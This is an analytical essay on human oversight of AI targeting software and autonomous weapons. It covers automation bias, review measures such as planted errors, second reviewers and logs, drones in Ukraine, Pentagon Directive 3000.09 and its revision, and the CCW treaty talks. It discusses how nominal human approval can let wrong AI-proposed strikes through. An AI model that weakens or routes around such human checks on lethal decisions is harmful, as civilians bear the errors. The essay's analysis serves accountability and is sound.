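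In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Kelman described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Under *authorisation*, people condone violence more readily because someone in authority has approved it. *Routinisation* breaks the work into small tasks, so people seldom ask whether it is right. Under *dehumanisation*, people stop applying moral rules to the victims. In a targeting cell, an official-looking score could serve as authorisation, a queue of files could make the work routine, and replacing names with identification numbers could dehumanise the victims.

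American forces in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to kill more people and to count anyone they killed as an enemy. The medic Wayne Smith called it "a real incentivizing of death". The later American drone campaign was first described as targeting confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but critics say it went on to kill many unimportant men. An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and knew him only as a "selector". Barack Obama, who ordered many of these strikes, said "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

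People made the decisions in all these cases, so this history doesn't show that keeping a person in the loop prevents systematic killing. The argument is therefore at least as relevant to decision-support systems as to autonomous weapons. B. said the machine's coldness made the work easier, which is close to what Renic and Schwarz predict, though he saw it as an advantage.

Renic and Schwarz chose examples of systems that went wrong. No-strike lists and the law of war are also systematic, and Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic methods are not always harmful. They do not measure whether restraint is weaker with AI than it was with older methods. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on their work and warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. This is plausible, because Elish cites research showing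 that pilots' flying skills fade when automation takes over, but that research is only indirect evidence about decisions to kill.

The number of strikes is easier to check. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrongful proposals, the machine lets through 30 and officers let through 50. The machine is safer as long as both receive the same number of proposals. But if faster targeting triples the number of wrongful proposals to 3,000, the machine will let through 90, and civilians will be in more danger than they were with the less accurate officers. This objection also applies to a system that only recommends strikes. An army can answer it only by limiting the number of strikes or by ensuring that the extra proposals aren't wrongful.

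### When accuracy should win

A defensive system should fire at a rocket falling towards a city if the airspace is clear and the system can hit the rocket more reliably than a person can. Firing would kill nobody, so concerns about dignity and mercy hardly apply, and a commander can be held accountable for switching the system on.

A strike on a man in an apartment building is different, but dignity and right reasons alone still don't justify 20 more wrongful strikes in every 1,000. The victims of those strikes would be harmed for the sake of a moral quality in other people's decisions. The objections about unequal risk, refusal and the number of strikes are stronger because they concern lives left out of the comparison between 50 wrongful strikes and 30. An army would have to count those lives too and show that the machine still saved lives overall.

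The army may not have to choose between the officers and the machine. If a strike needed approval from both, and their errors were independent, 1.5 wrongful strikes in 1,000 would get through. The real number would be higher because both would often rely on the same records. The army would also lose some sound strikes when the officers or the machine wrongly rejected them. But when there is time for both checks, the machine's lower error rate is a reason to add its veto to the officers' rather than remove theirs.

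## What would make human oversight effective

Having officers approve strikes alongside a machine makes sense only if the officers can find mistakes and act on them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an influential account of what this takes, sets out two conditions, tracking and tracing. The two philosophers had autonomous weapons in mind, but the conditions apply just as well to people approving targets that software proposes.

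### Tracking and tracing

*Tracking* means that the people, software and weapons together respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts behind them. Suppose a commander refuses to bomb a house with children in it. The army's method of checking must correctly report whether children are there, and the strike must depend on the answer. A method can seem reliable without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Checking that a target's voice is male fails in a similar way, because a fighter, his brother and a male bakery driver would all pass.

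*Tracing* requires that at least one person among those who design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and realises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without bad intent. The programmers know the software's weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the software.

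An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has full control of it. They leave open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. An army could therefore claim to meet both conditions without proof, unless someone turns them into requirements that an inspector can check.

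### Five requirements

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, compares four definitions of meaningful human control in *The End of the Loop*. Together, they require time to deliberate, sufficient information, trained operators and a way to stop an attack. None requires evidence from a source other than the machine, which the people who reviewed the Minab site needed most. Adding it gives five requirements.

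| Requirement | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Time | How long reviewers spend on a file, and whether an unfinished review holds up the strike |
| Information | Whether reviewers can open the original recording or picture and see its date |
| Competence | How many deliberately planted errors reviewers find |
| Independence | Whether reviewers use any evidence that the software did not |
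| Authority to refuse | Whether a refusal stops the strike, and what happens to the careers of people who refuse |

Strength in one of these conditions cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, an expert with a week to review a file will still miss an error that appears in every record.

Villar, a legal researcher, doubts that such requirements can make human review of machine-generated targets effective. She argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that people can judge information for themselves when software only presents it, but lack the context they need when it delivers a finished target profile. That is a good reason to show reviewers the evidence before the conclusion. But reviewers can also check a finished profile against the evidence, as some Israeli units reportedly did when they listened for a man to mention his role in Hamas's military wing.

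### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An army can hide the software's score from analysts until they have examined the recordings and pictures and written down whether the potential target seems to be a fighter and how sure they are.

Civilian experiments suggest that it matters whether people see the evidence or the AI's output first. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covered 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. People who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. That pattern did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

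Asking analysts how sure they are may also be useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds that people would switch to the AI's answer. The analysis covered only 27 people and can't show that confidence itself made them keep their own answers.

This measure takes a few minutes per file, and it can backfire. An analyst who has written "no children" may stick to that answer even when the software correctly warns that children are present. When the two answers differ, the analyst should therefore re-examine the evidence without favoring either one.

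Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that the software chose the file. The army could mix files of ordinary residents in with the software's proposals, so that a file's appearance on the screen would no longer be evidence against the person in it. Adding one such file for every four proposals would increase the reviewers' workload by a quarter.

### Evidence the software has not used

Wolf distinguishes two ways a reviewer can catch a wrong proposal. One is a plausibility test, where the reviewer looks at some of the software's own data and asks, "Does this look right?" The other is to check something the software has not yet taken into account. Wolf calls the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches the detection rate.

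Listening for a male voice is a check of the second type, but a very weak one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilians, and 95 of those civilians are men. The voice check catches the other five. If analysts instead look for recent evidence of a military role, and find it for 90 per cent of the fighters and, mistakenly, for 20 per cent of the civilians, they catch 80 civilians but also reject 90 of the 900 fighters. Wolf counts those lost targets and the extra hours as military disadvantages of the precaution.

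People need to keep checking the target until the strike. Wolf points out that carefully assessing whether a factory is a lawful target is wasted effort if the pilot flies too high to tell it from the factory next door.

### Dates and sources on the screen

The screen could show the source and the date of last observation beside each fact in a target file. The date of observation matters more than the date of the latest edit, because a clerk may have corrected the spelling of a street name yesterday in a ten-year-old entry. The screen should also group facts with a common origin, because five entries copied from one database are only one source.

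This is probably the easiest measure to adopt where the records already contain the dates. Where they don't, "date unknown" is a useful warning. The main risk is that reviewers learn to ignore warnings, because a single age limit will mark every file if they all contain some old fact. It would be better to base limits on how quickly each kind of fact changes. A building's coordinates stay the same for decades, but its use can change in a week. If a fact about use is past its limit, approval should be blocked until someone has checked it with a new picture or a phone call.

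### Planted errors

An army can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by slipping files with known errors into their normal work. One file might contain a mistranslated message, and another might list a school as a barracks. A supervisor keeps a list of the planted files, and the software stops them from reaching an aircrew. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work on a similar idea called "reliance drills".

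*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) offers a way to score the results. A reviewer who changes a right answer to match wrong advice is *over-relying* on the AI, and one who keeps the right answer despite that advice shows *correct self-reliance*. Telling the two apart requires a record of the reviewer's first answer, which is another reason to collect it. This scoring leaves out cases where the reviewer and the software were both wrong from the start, so the army should also count every planted error that gets through.

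The army needs many files with planted errors to measure how often reviewers miss them. A reviewer who catches all 20 could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such errors, while a perfect score on 100 would lower that limit to 3 per cent. At half an hour each, 100 files take 50 hours, so it is more practical to measure a team than each person in it. The test will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors if the planted ones are easier to spot. Old cases in which investigators later proved the target file wrong would make the best test files.

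### Second reviewers and mandatory vetting

A reviewer with the same error rate as the West Point cadets would pass about 31 of 100 wrong proposals. A second, independent reviewer with that error rate would reduce this to about ten. To stay independent, the second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's answer and should use a different source where possible.

Two reviewers take twice as many hours as one and reject more sound targets. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound targets, independently of the other, both will approve 81 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single reviewer. When the reviewers disagree, it would be safer to hold the strike until someone finds new evidence than to let a senior officer break the tie, though the officer will be tempted to do so.

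Vetting by intelligence agencies brings in people from outside the unit that wants the strike. American doctrine leaves it optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab. An army could make it compulsory whenever a target lies within a set distance of a school or hospital. The army would have to identify those sites from public maps and lists from health and education authorities as well as the targeting database, since that database listed the Minab school as military.

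The distance must be chosen carefully in a city. If a city of 100 square kilometres had 500 schools and hospitals, a radius of 200 metres around each would cover up to 63 per cent of it, and the agencies might have so many files that they start approving them as hastily as everyone else. A radius of 100 metres would cover at most 16 per cent. There seems to be no public evidence on how many targeting errors second reviewers or compulsory vetting catch, so an army that adopts either should test it with planted errors.

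### A limit on files per reviewer

Wolf lists time, working hours, training and the choice of operators among the factors that probably determine whether a plausibility test works. Limiting the number of files each operator reviews per shift protects review time and working hours. If a proper review takes half an hour, an operator should handle at most 20 files in a ten-hour shift, or fewer with breaks. Unreviewed proposals must wait or expire, because if they went ahead, the limit would only change which targets go unchecked.

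Reviewing each target for half an hour would take fewer people than it may seem. Israel attacked about 430 targets per day early in the Gaza war, so the reviews would take 215 hours a day. That is 22 people working ten-hour shifts, or 43 with a second reviewer for each target, out of the roughly 300 soldiers in the target centre. The half hour covers only desk work, however, and hiring more reviewers would not shorten the nights that someone has to spend watching a house.

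A daily limit can also turn into a quota. If commanders expect everyone to review 20 files a day, reviewers will rush the hard files to reach 20. Managers should be allowed to see that someone finished only four.

### Logs and rejected proposals

A useful log records what was on the reviewer's screen, which evidence they opened, their first and final judgements, and the reasons for any change. It should also name the person who set the software's cut-off score. Darapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book about civilian systems, call such a chain from source data to effects "decision–action lineage". In targeting, this record would let an investigator trace a bad strike to the person who could have prevented it, even if someone else approved it.

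Armies are more likely to investigate strikes than rejected proposals, but a strike may destroy evidence of whether the target was valid. After a rejection, the person is still alive and the building is still standing, so investigators have a better chance of finding out whether the software or the reviewer was right. Regularly investigating a sample of rejections would show whether the software keeps making the same mistake and whether reviewers are turning down valid targets. The log should also show whether a rejected proposal is resubmitted the next day to a different reviewer with the same evidence. A rejection should stand until there is new evidence.

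Logging can change reviewers' behaviour in unwelcome ways. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when the person evaluating them could see how much they used it. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. In targeting, this would help only if reviewers became more suspicious of the bad proposals specifically. Armies can reduce the problem by judging reviewers on whether they catch planted errors and raise correct warnings, and never on how often they agree with the machine.

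### Limits set before launch

All these measures apply while someone is deciding whether to approve a strike. With an autonomous weapon, people have to exercise judgement earlier, by limiting where it may search, how long it may operate and what types of target it may attack. Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that following NATO's targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to come at the last moment, but doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough.

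DiNapoli describes three ways to control a system: designing and testing it, operating it, and supervising it. Less of one requires more of another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead in the park because he has taught her to stop at the road, but keeps a neighbour's child within reach.

Human control before launch works best when little can change afterwards. Suppose a drone is allowed to search four square kilometres for rocket trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. In open country with one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, it would make an average of 0.04 mistakes per search. In a city with 500 per square kilometre, it would make 20. To get the city average down to 0.04, the commander would have to shrink the search area to 8,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch, and keep the search short because new vehicles arrive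 all the time. To choose such a small area, the commander would already have to know almost exactly where the truck was, and would have much less need for a drone that searches.

Limits on target type also protect civilians less in a city. A warship or a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a civilian who takes part in the fighting can lose and regain protection within minutes. Villar concludes that advance assessments may not be meaningful when a target's status depends on circumstances at the time.

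DiNapoli adds a case in which the target's status is not in doubt. An autonomous drone follows a group of fighters through a crowded street. They turn into a quieter one, where an attack would kill some civilians but not an excessive number, and the drone lawfully fires. Had it waited one more block, no civilians would have been nearby. As with the girl with the radio, an engineer would need to have planned for the case. Here the engineer would also need to have specified how long the drone should wait and how great a risk of losing the fighters to accept, which a person watching the street could decide on the spot.

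### Drones that finish an attack alone

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want to exercise control earlier. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a pilot who has found a target may lose the picture just before impact. In the simplest form of autonomous guidance, the operator chooses the target on video, and software keeps it in view and steers the drone to it. In August 2026, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment told 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, that such drones could complete their mission after jamming cut the link. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone from one company, The Fourth Law. Russia also has drones with AI.

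If a drone flies the last ten seconds of an attack alone, a person has still selected the target, and the attack can be traced to that operator. When the target is a tank in an open field, the operator's judgement will very probably still hold when the drone arrives.

In ten seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres, which may take it past a bus stop. The truck the operator chose may pass behind a bus, and the software may pick up a different truck on the other side. Children may come out of a doorway. An operator with a working link could break off the attack, as the law requires when an attack turns out to be unlawful, but nobody can once the link fails. There seem to be no public figures on how often this kind of guidance hits the wrong object in a city.

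Russian drones have struck places where civilians gather. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, opens with a woman collapsing after a drone exploded at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. An army lorry and a family car can be side by side at a petrol station, and either may leave first.

Commanders could decide before launch what a drone does if it loses its link to the operator. Over open ground, it might continue its attack. In a built-up area, it might continue only if the link failed in the last second or two before impact, and otherwise steer towards an empty spot the operator had marked. The army would lose some drones and miss some targets as a result.

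A drone that loses its link and finishes an attack on a target a person chose is very different from one that searches for a new target. If the drone can choose another target, the operator's judgement about the original one no longer protects people near the new one. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), who studies weapons technology, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could be operating within a few years. She worries that the incentives to use them will push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilians.

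### Does slower review lose battles?

An army that takes time to check its targets may lose to one that doesn't. This concern is serious, although Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law and sells AI drones, was not citing a measurement when he told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance ethics against survival. If Ukraine loses a battle, civilians may lose their homes or their lives, so delay can also lead to civilian deaths.

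DiNapoli replies that this reasoning would count against every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. He is right that a military disadvantage is not enough reason to reject a rule. But some restraints create a much greater disadvantage than others, and soldiers under fire are entitled to ask how much a particular check would disadvantage them.

What makes human oversight effective depends largely on how long the target will remain available. A rocket in flight leaves no time for review. A mobile gun may leave within minutes, so a half-hour review would often let it escape and fire again. A building that has been on file for years will still be there tomorrow, so there is time to review the decision to strike it.

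Reviewing fixed targets need not reduce the number of strikes. Suppose an air force can attack 100 targets a day and has 1,000 on its list. The last target waits ten days, which gives reviewers time to examine it. As long as they clear 100 files a day, review does not hold up the aircraft. In a surprise attack, many targets have to be ready at once, but planners can review them before the war starts, as they could have done at Minab. Checking also saves some bombs, since every strike on a wrongly identified building uses a weapon that could have hit a real target.

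The objection is strongest for fleeting targets in a city, where a review can let a dangerous fighter get away and a hasty strike can kill a family. On Wolf's reading of the law, a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. An army may skip a half-hour check on a gun crew that is firing at its troops, though it must still be able to tell fighters from civilians and must not cause excessive harm. The same argument doesn't apply to a man asleep at home, whom the army could watch until morning. An army also has to know what its checks achieve before it can claim that their military disadvantage is too great. It needs planted errors and logs to find out, and these are what a hurried army is most likely to drop.

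## What states require of the human decision-maker

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but each army decides for itself what that means for an officer with a queue of target files to review. No treaty requires an army to plant errors in those files to test its reviewers, or to record what the reviewers saw on their screens. Governments have been trying to agree on more specific rules for over a decade, but they have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, although the systems used for the strikes in Gaza and on the school in Minab only recommended targets.

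### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. Its second edition (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources, and operators need training in what it can and can't do.

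The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence must also approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before formal development and again before the forces start using them. Before development, they check whether the design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change in the software, the kind of target or the surroundings requires a new review. If the officials approved a drone for hunting tanks in a desert, the army would probably need new approval before using it to hunt rocket trucks in a city.

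The table applies the 2023 definitions to four cases.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches a district for any rocket truck | Autonomous, because a type of truck is not a "specific target group" | Yes |
| A drone that attacks three particular trucks an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A supervised system that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence against objects | No |
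| Planning software that recommends a garage, which an aircrew then bombs | Outside the directive if the software is not itself a weapon system | No |

The third exemption does not cover attacks on people. A system that guarded the same base by choosing and shooting intruders would need the full review, even with an operator watching.

When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews but not the general requirement for human judgement. Legislative text titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, requires notice of such waivers. The directive binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone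 strikes abroad.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The 2023 revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version, including this phrase.

Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship under missile attack has no time for the review that a fixed building should get. But a flexible standard constrains an army only if someone decides what is appropriate in each case, and the directive gives the senior reviewers no minimum to apply. They could accept a design in which the commander's only judgement is to choose a type of target and an area the day before. The requirement also concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon with a clear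 screen and a working stop button could meet it even if its operator is responsible for forty drones at once.

The directive also leaves open how many unintended attacks are acceptable. It defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so somebody has to decide what those levels are, as with the cut-off score for a target list.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to select the target. Software may find possible targets, point them out and rank the selected ones, provided that the operator retains control over the selection. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator looks or what evidence he or she sees, so accepting a hundred proposals in an hour would count as selecting a hundred targets.

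### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also ordered yearly reviews after that, so that the policy keeps pace with AI. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, gave the deadline as early September. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

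The summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that the White House wanted the update to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and the authority of those running operations, and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting their obligations. Respect for the chain of command protects civilians from a weapon that does something its commander didn't want, but not from a commander whose orders accept too much civilian harm.

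In a letter to the Pentagon that month, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for such weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm while it developed, tested and fielded them (Gallego, 2026). The question came after the department had cut its civilian-harm teams. He also asked how the new directive would guard against the risks of acting on targets that AI recommends, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026). The 2023 edition leaves that question largely unanswered.

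### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could put some of these requirements into law, and a defence secretary could not then rewrite them. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but attaches conditions. Human operators must be able to supervise the systems and to intervene or end an attack. The systems must have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and must record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

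The draft would also write the directive's senior reviews into law, create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Much of it came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. A committee draft has no legal force unless both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

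The records and the register would add most to the 2023 directive. In the Minab case, a record of the data and logic behind the recommendation could show which entry Maven used and how old it was. A register that included near misses could help commands find similar errors before anyone died. If a reviewer in one command refused a strike because the supposed barracks was a school, other commands could search their own lists for entries from the same source. That would work only if the Pentagon applied the rules to software that recommends targets as well as to weapons, and if people could report near misses without damaging their careers.

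Testing is the draft's weak point. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Requiring every weapon to pass a demanding test might delay weapons, or the tests might become less demanding.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

While Congress debated legal limits, the AI company Anthropic tried to set some by contract. Its terms for work with the Pentagon included safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon was moving to a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it asked Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Anthropic refused, and in February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented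 coercive actions against a prominent American technology firm.

The June memorandum then made it general policy to put pressure on suppliers. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs the defence secretary and the heads of other agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Other suppliers therefore know that they could lose their government business over a similar refusal.

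The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a software company's management, and an army would face a serious risk if a supplier could restrict a tool during a war. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit because the law has no specific rule on how much autonomy a weapon may have, and American policy already permits autonomous weapons after review. The developer may also know better than the buyer where a model is unreliable, and can act on that knowledge by refusing to sell the model for a particular purpose.

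A contract is still a poor substitute for a law, because an army can turn to a less cautious supplier and the public may never see the terms. The disputed safeguard was also narrower than it may sound. It did not rule out Claude's reported role in proposing targets in Iran, because humans approved the strikes.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands run American operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field. The new command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters.

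*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets two deadlines. The Pentagon must send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command must start work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo's two signatories wrote that, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate committee's draft act would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

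The approved mission is to quickly build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and to win the "cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Protecting civilians is not part of the mission as Vincent quotes it. The omission alone proves little, since mission statements are brief and the command would still have to obey the law of war. Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders must also use autonomous weapons only in ways that fit the weapons' testing and approval and the operators' training.

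A single headquarters could make those duties easier to enforce, because one commander would be answerable for training and one office could collect reports of failures. But it could also become the strongest advocate for rapid approval. New drones are easy to count, while a civilian whom a drone misidentified as a fighter may never be recorded. The command would need the kind of staff Gallego was asking about, whose job is to find such cases.

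### How the Geneva mandate lost the word "negotiate"

International talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons, with a draft protocol ready by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Schialer's proposal allowed 15 days of negotiation a year. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft within one year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

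The decision fell to a five-day conference in Geneva in November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then became weaker. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account gives the successive wordings:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
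- On Friday afternoon, states considered a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the result would be binding.
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

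The Russian delegation had reportedly told others that it lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The final decision gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They will again need consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding version.

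Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because states agreed for the first time in this forum to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not agree that it must impose any obligations.

*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A large majority was willing to start negotiations, but a state that is open to negotiating may still reject the resulting treaty.

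### The case for a treaty and the case against

The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. They and most other governments held that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

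Both sides can draw on the Minab case. The UN fact-finding mission concluded under existing law that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target. That supports the view that existing law applies whatever software an army uses. But the mission reached its finding more than six months after the children died. A more specific rule, such as one requiring planners to check how a building is used within a set number of days before attacking it, would tell them beforehand what they have to do.

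Voluntary norms are quicker to agree on and easier to revise as the technology changes, and countries that would never sign a treaty may accept them. But states can ignore them without penalty. A treaty binds the states that join it, but those most likely to use the weapons may stay out. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs gave up on consensus and wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The mine ban still changed what many armies bought and used, though several of Russia's neighbours have left it since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

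Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to go outside the convention. A separate treaty could be stricter because no opponent would have a veto, but it would bind few of the armies that use the most advanced targeting software.

In 2022, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of any human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, a drone that can be switched off falls outside the ban. Britain has said it opposes weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", but in earlier rounds of the talks it preferred guidance under existing law to a new treaty. Israel also argued that existing law was enough, and suggested that autonomy could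 help armies comply with it.

### The limits the ICRC proposes

The ICRC has urged states since 2021 to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other is any autonomous weapon that targets people. For the rest, it wants limits on:

- the type of target, such as only objects that are military by nature;
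- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situations in which armies use them, such as only where no civilians are present;
- the design, so that people can supervise the weapon and intervene in time.

The ICRC followed these proposals with a working paper in August 2026 that set out critical elements for a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). During the Geneva conference, it warned in a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

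These limits are much more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and they would rule out most autonomous attacks in cities. A drone could not circle the bakery's district looking for fighters, because its targets would be people. It could not look for rocket trucks there either, if the limits confined autonomous weapons to places without civilians. A ship on the open sea could still use an automatic system against incoming missiles.

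An army fighting in a city would object that these limits let an enemy protect its trucks from autonomous drones by parking them among civilians. The army could still attack the trucks with a weapon that a person directs, subject to the ordinary rules, but it would lose the use of autonomous drones there. That loss would matter most when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator.

### Software that only recommends

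The ICRC's limits would not cover the software that proposed the garage as a target. UN guidance, as Jurist reports it, defines autonomous weapons to exclude Lavender, the Gospel and Maven as long as a person approves each strike. The Geneva experts could therefore finish a strong, binding protocol in 2028 that did not cover the methods reported in Gaza or the planning of the Minab strike.

Such a protocol could even make nominal approval more attractive. Suppose it banned a system that struck a hundred buildings a day by itself. An army could comply by adding an officer who approves each strike in thirty-six seconds, and civilians would be hardly any safer. To prevent this, the protocol would have to require that the person approving each strike has enough time and evidence to identify a wrong target, and the power to reject it.

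CSIS wants the Pentagon to update its definitions so that the chain of software leading to a strike is itself treated as a weapon system. That change alone would not require senior review of software that only points out targets for an operator to select, because the 2023 directive would class it as semi-autonomous.

But it would come under the directive's general requirements, some of which are directly relevant to the failures at Minab. Developers would have to make clear which actions the software performs and which the operator must perform. Some of Maven's users reportedly thought it would flag stale records, and a clear notice that it did not might have led someone to check the date. Staff would also have to be able to audit the data sources, and testers would have to use realistic conditions, which for a targeting database should include old and contradictory entries.

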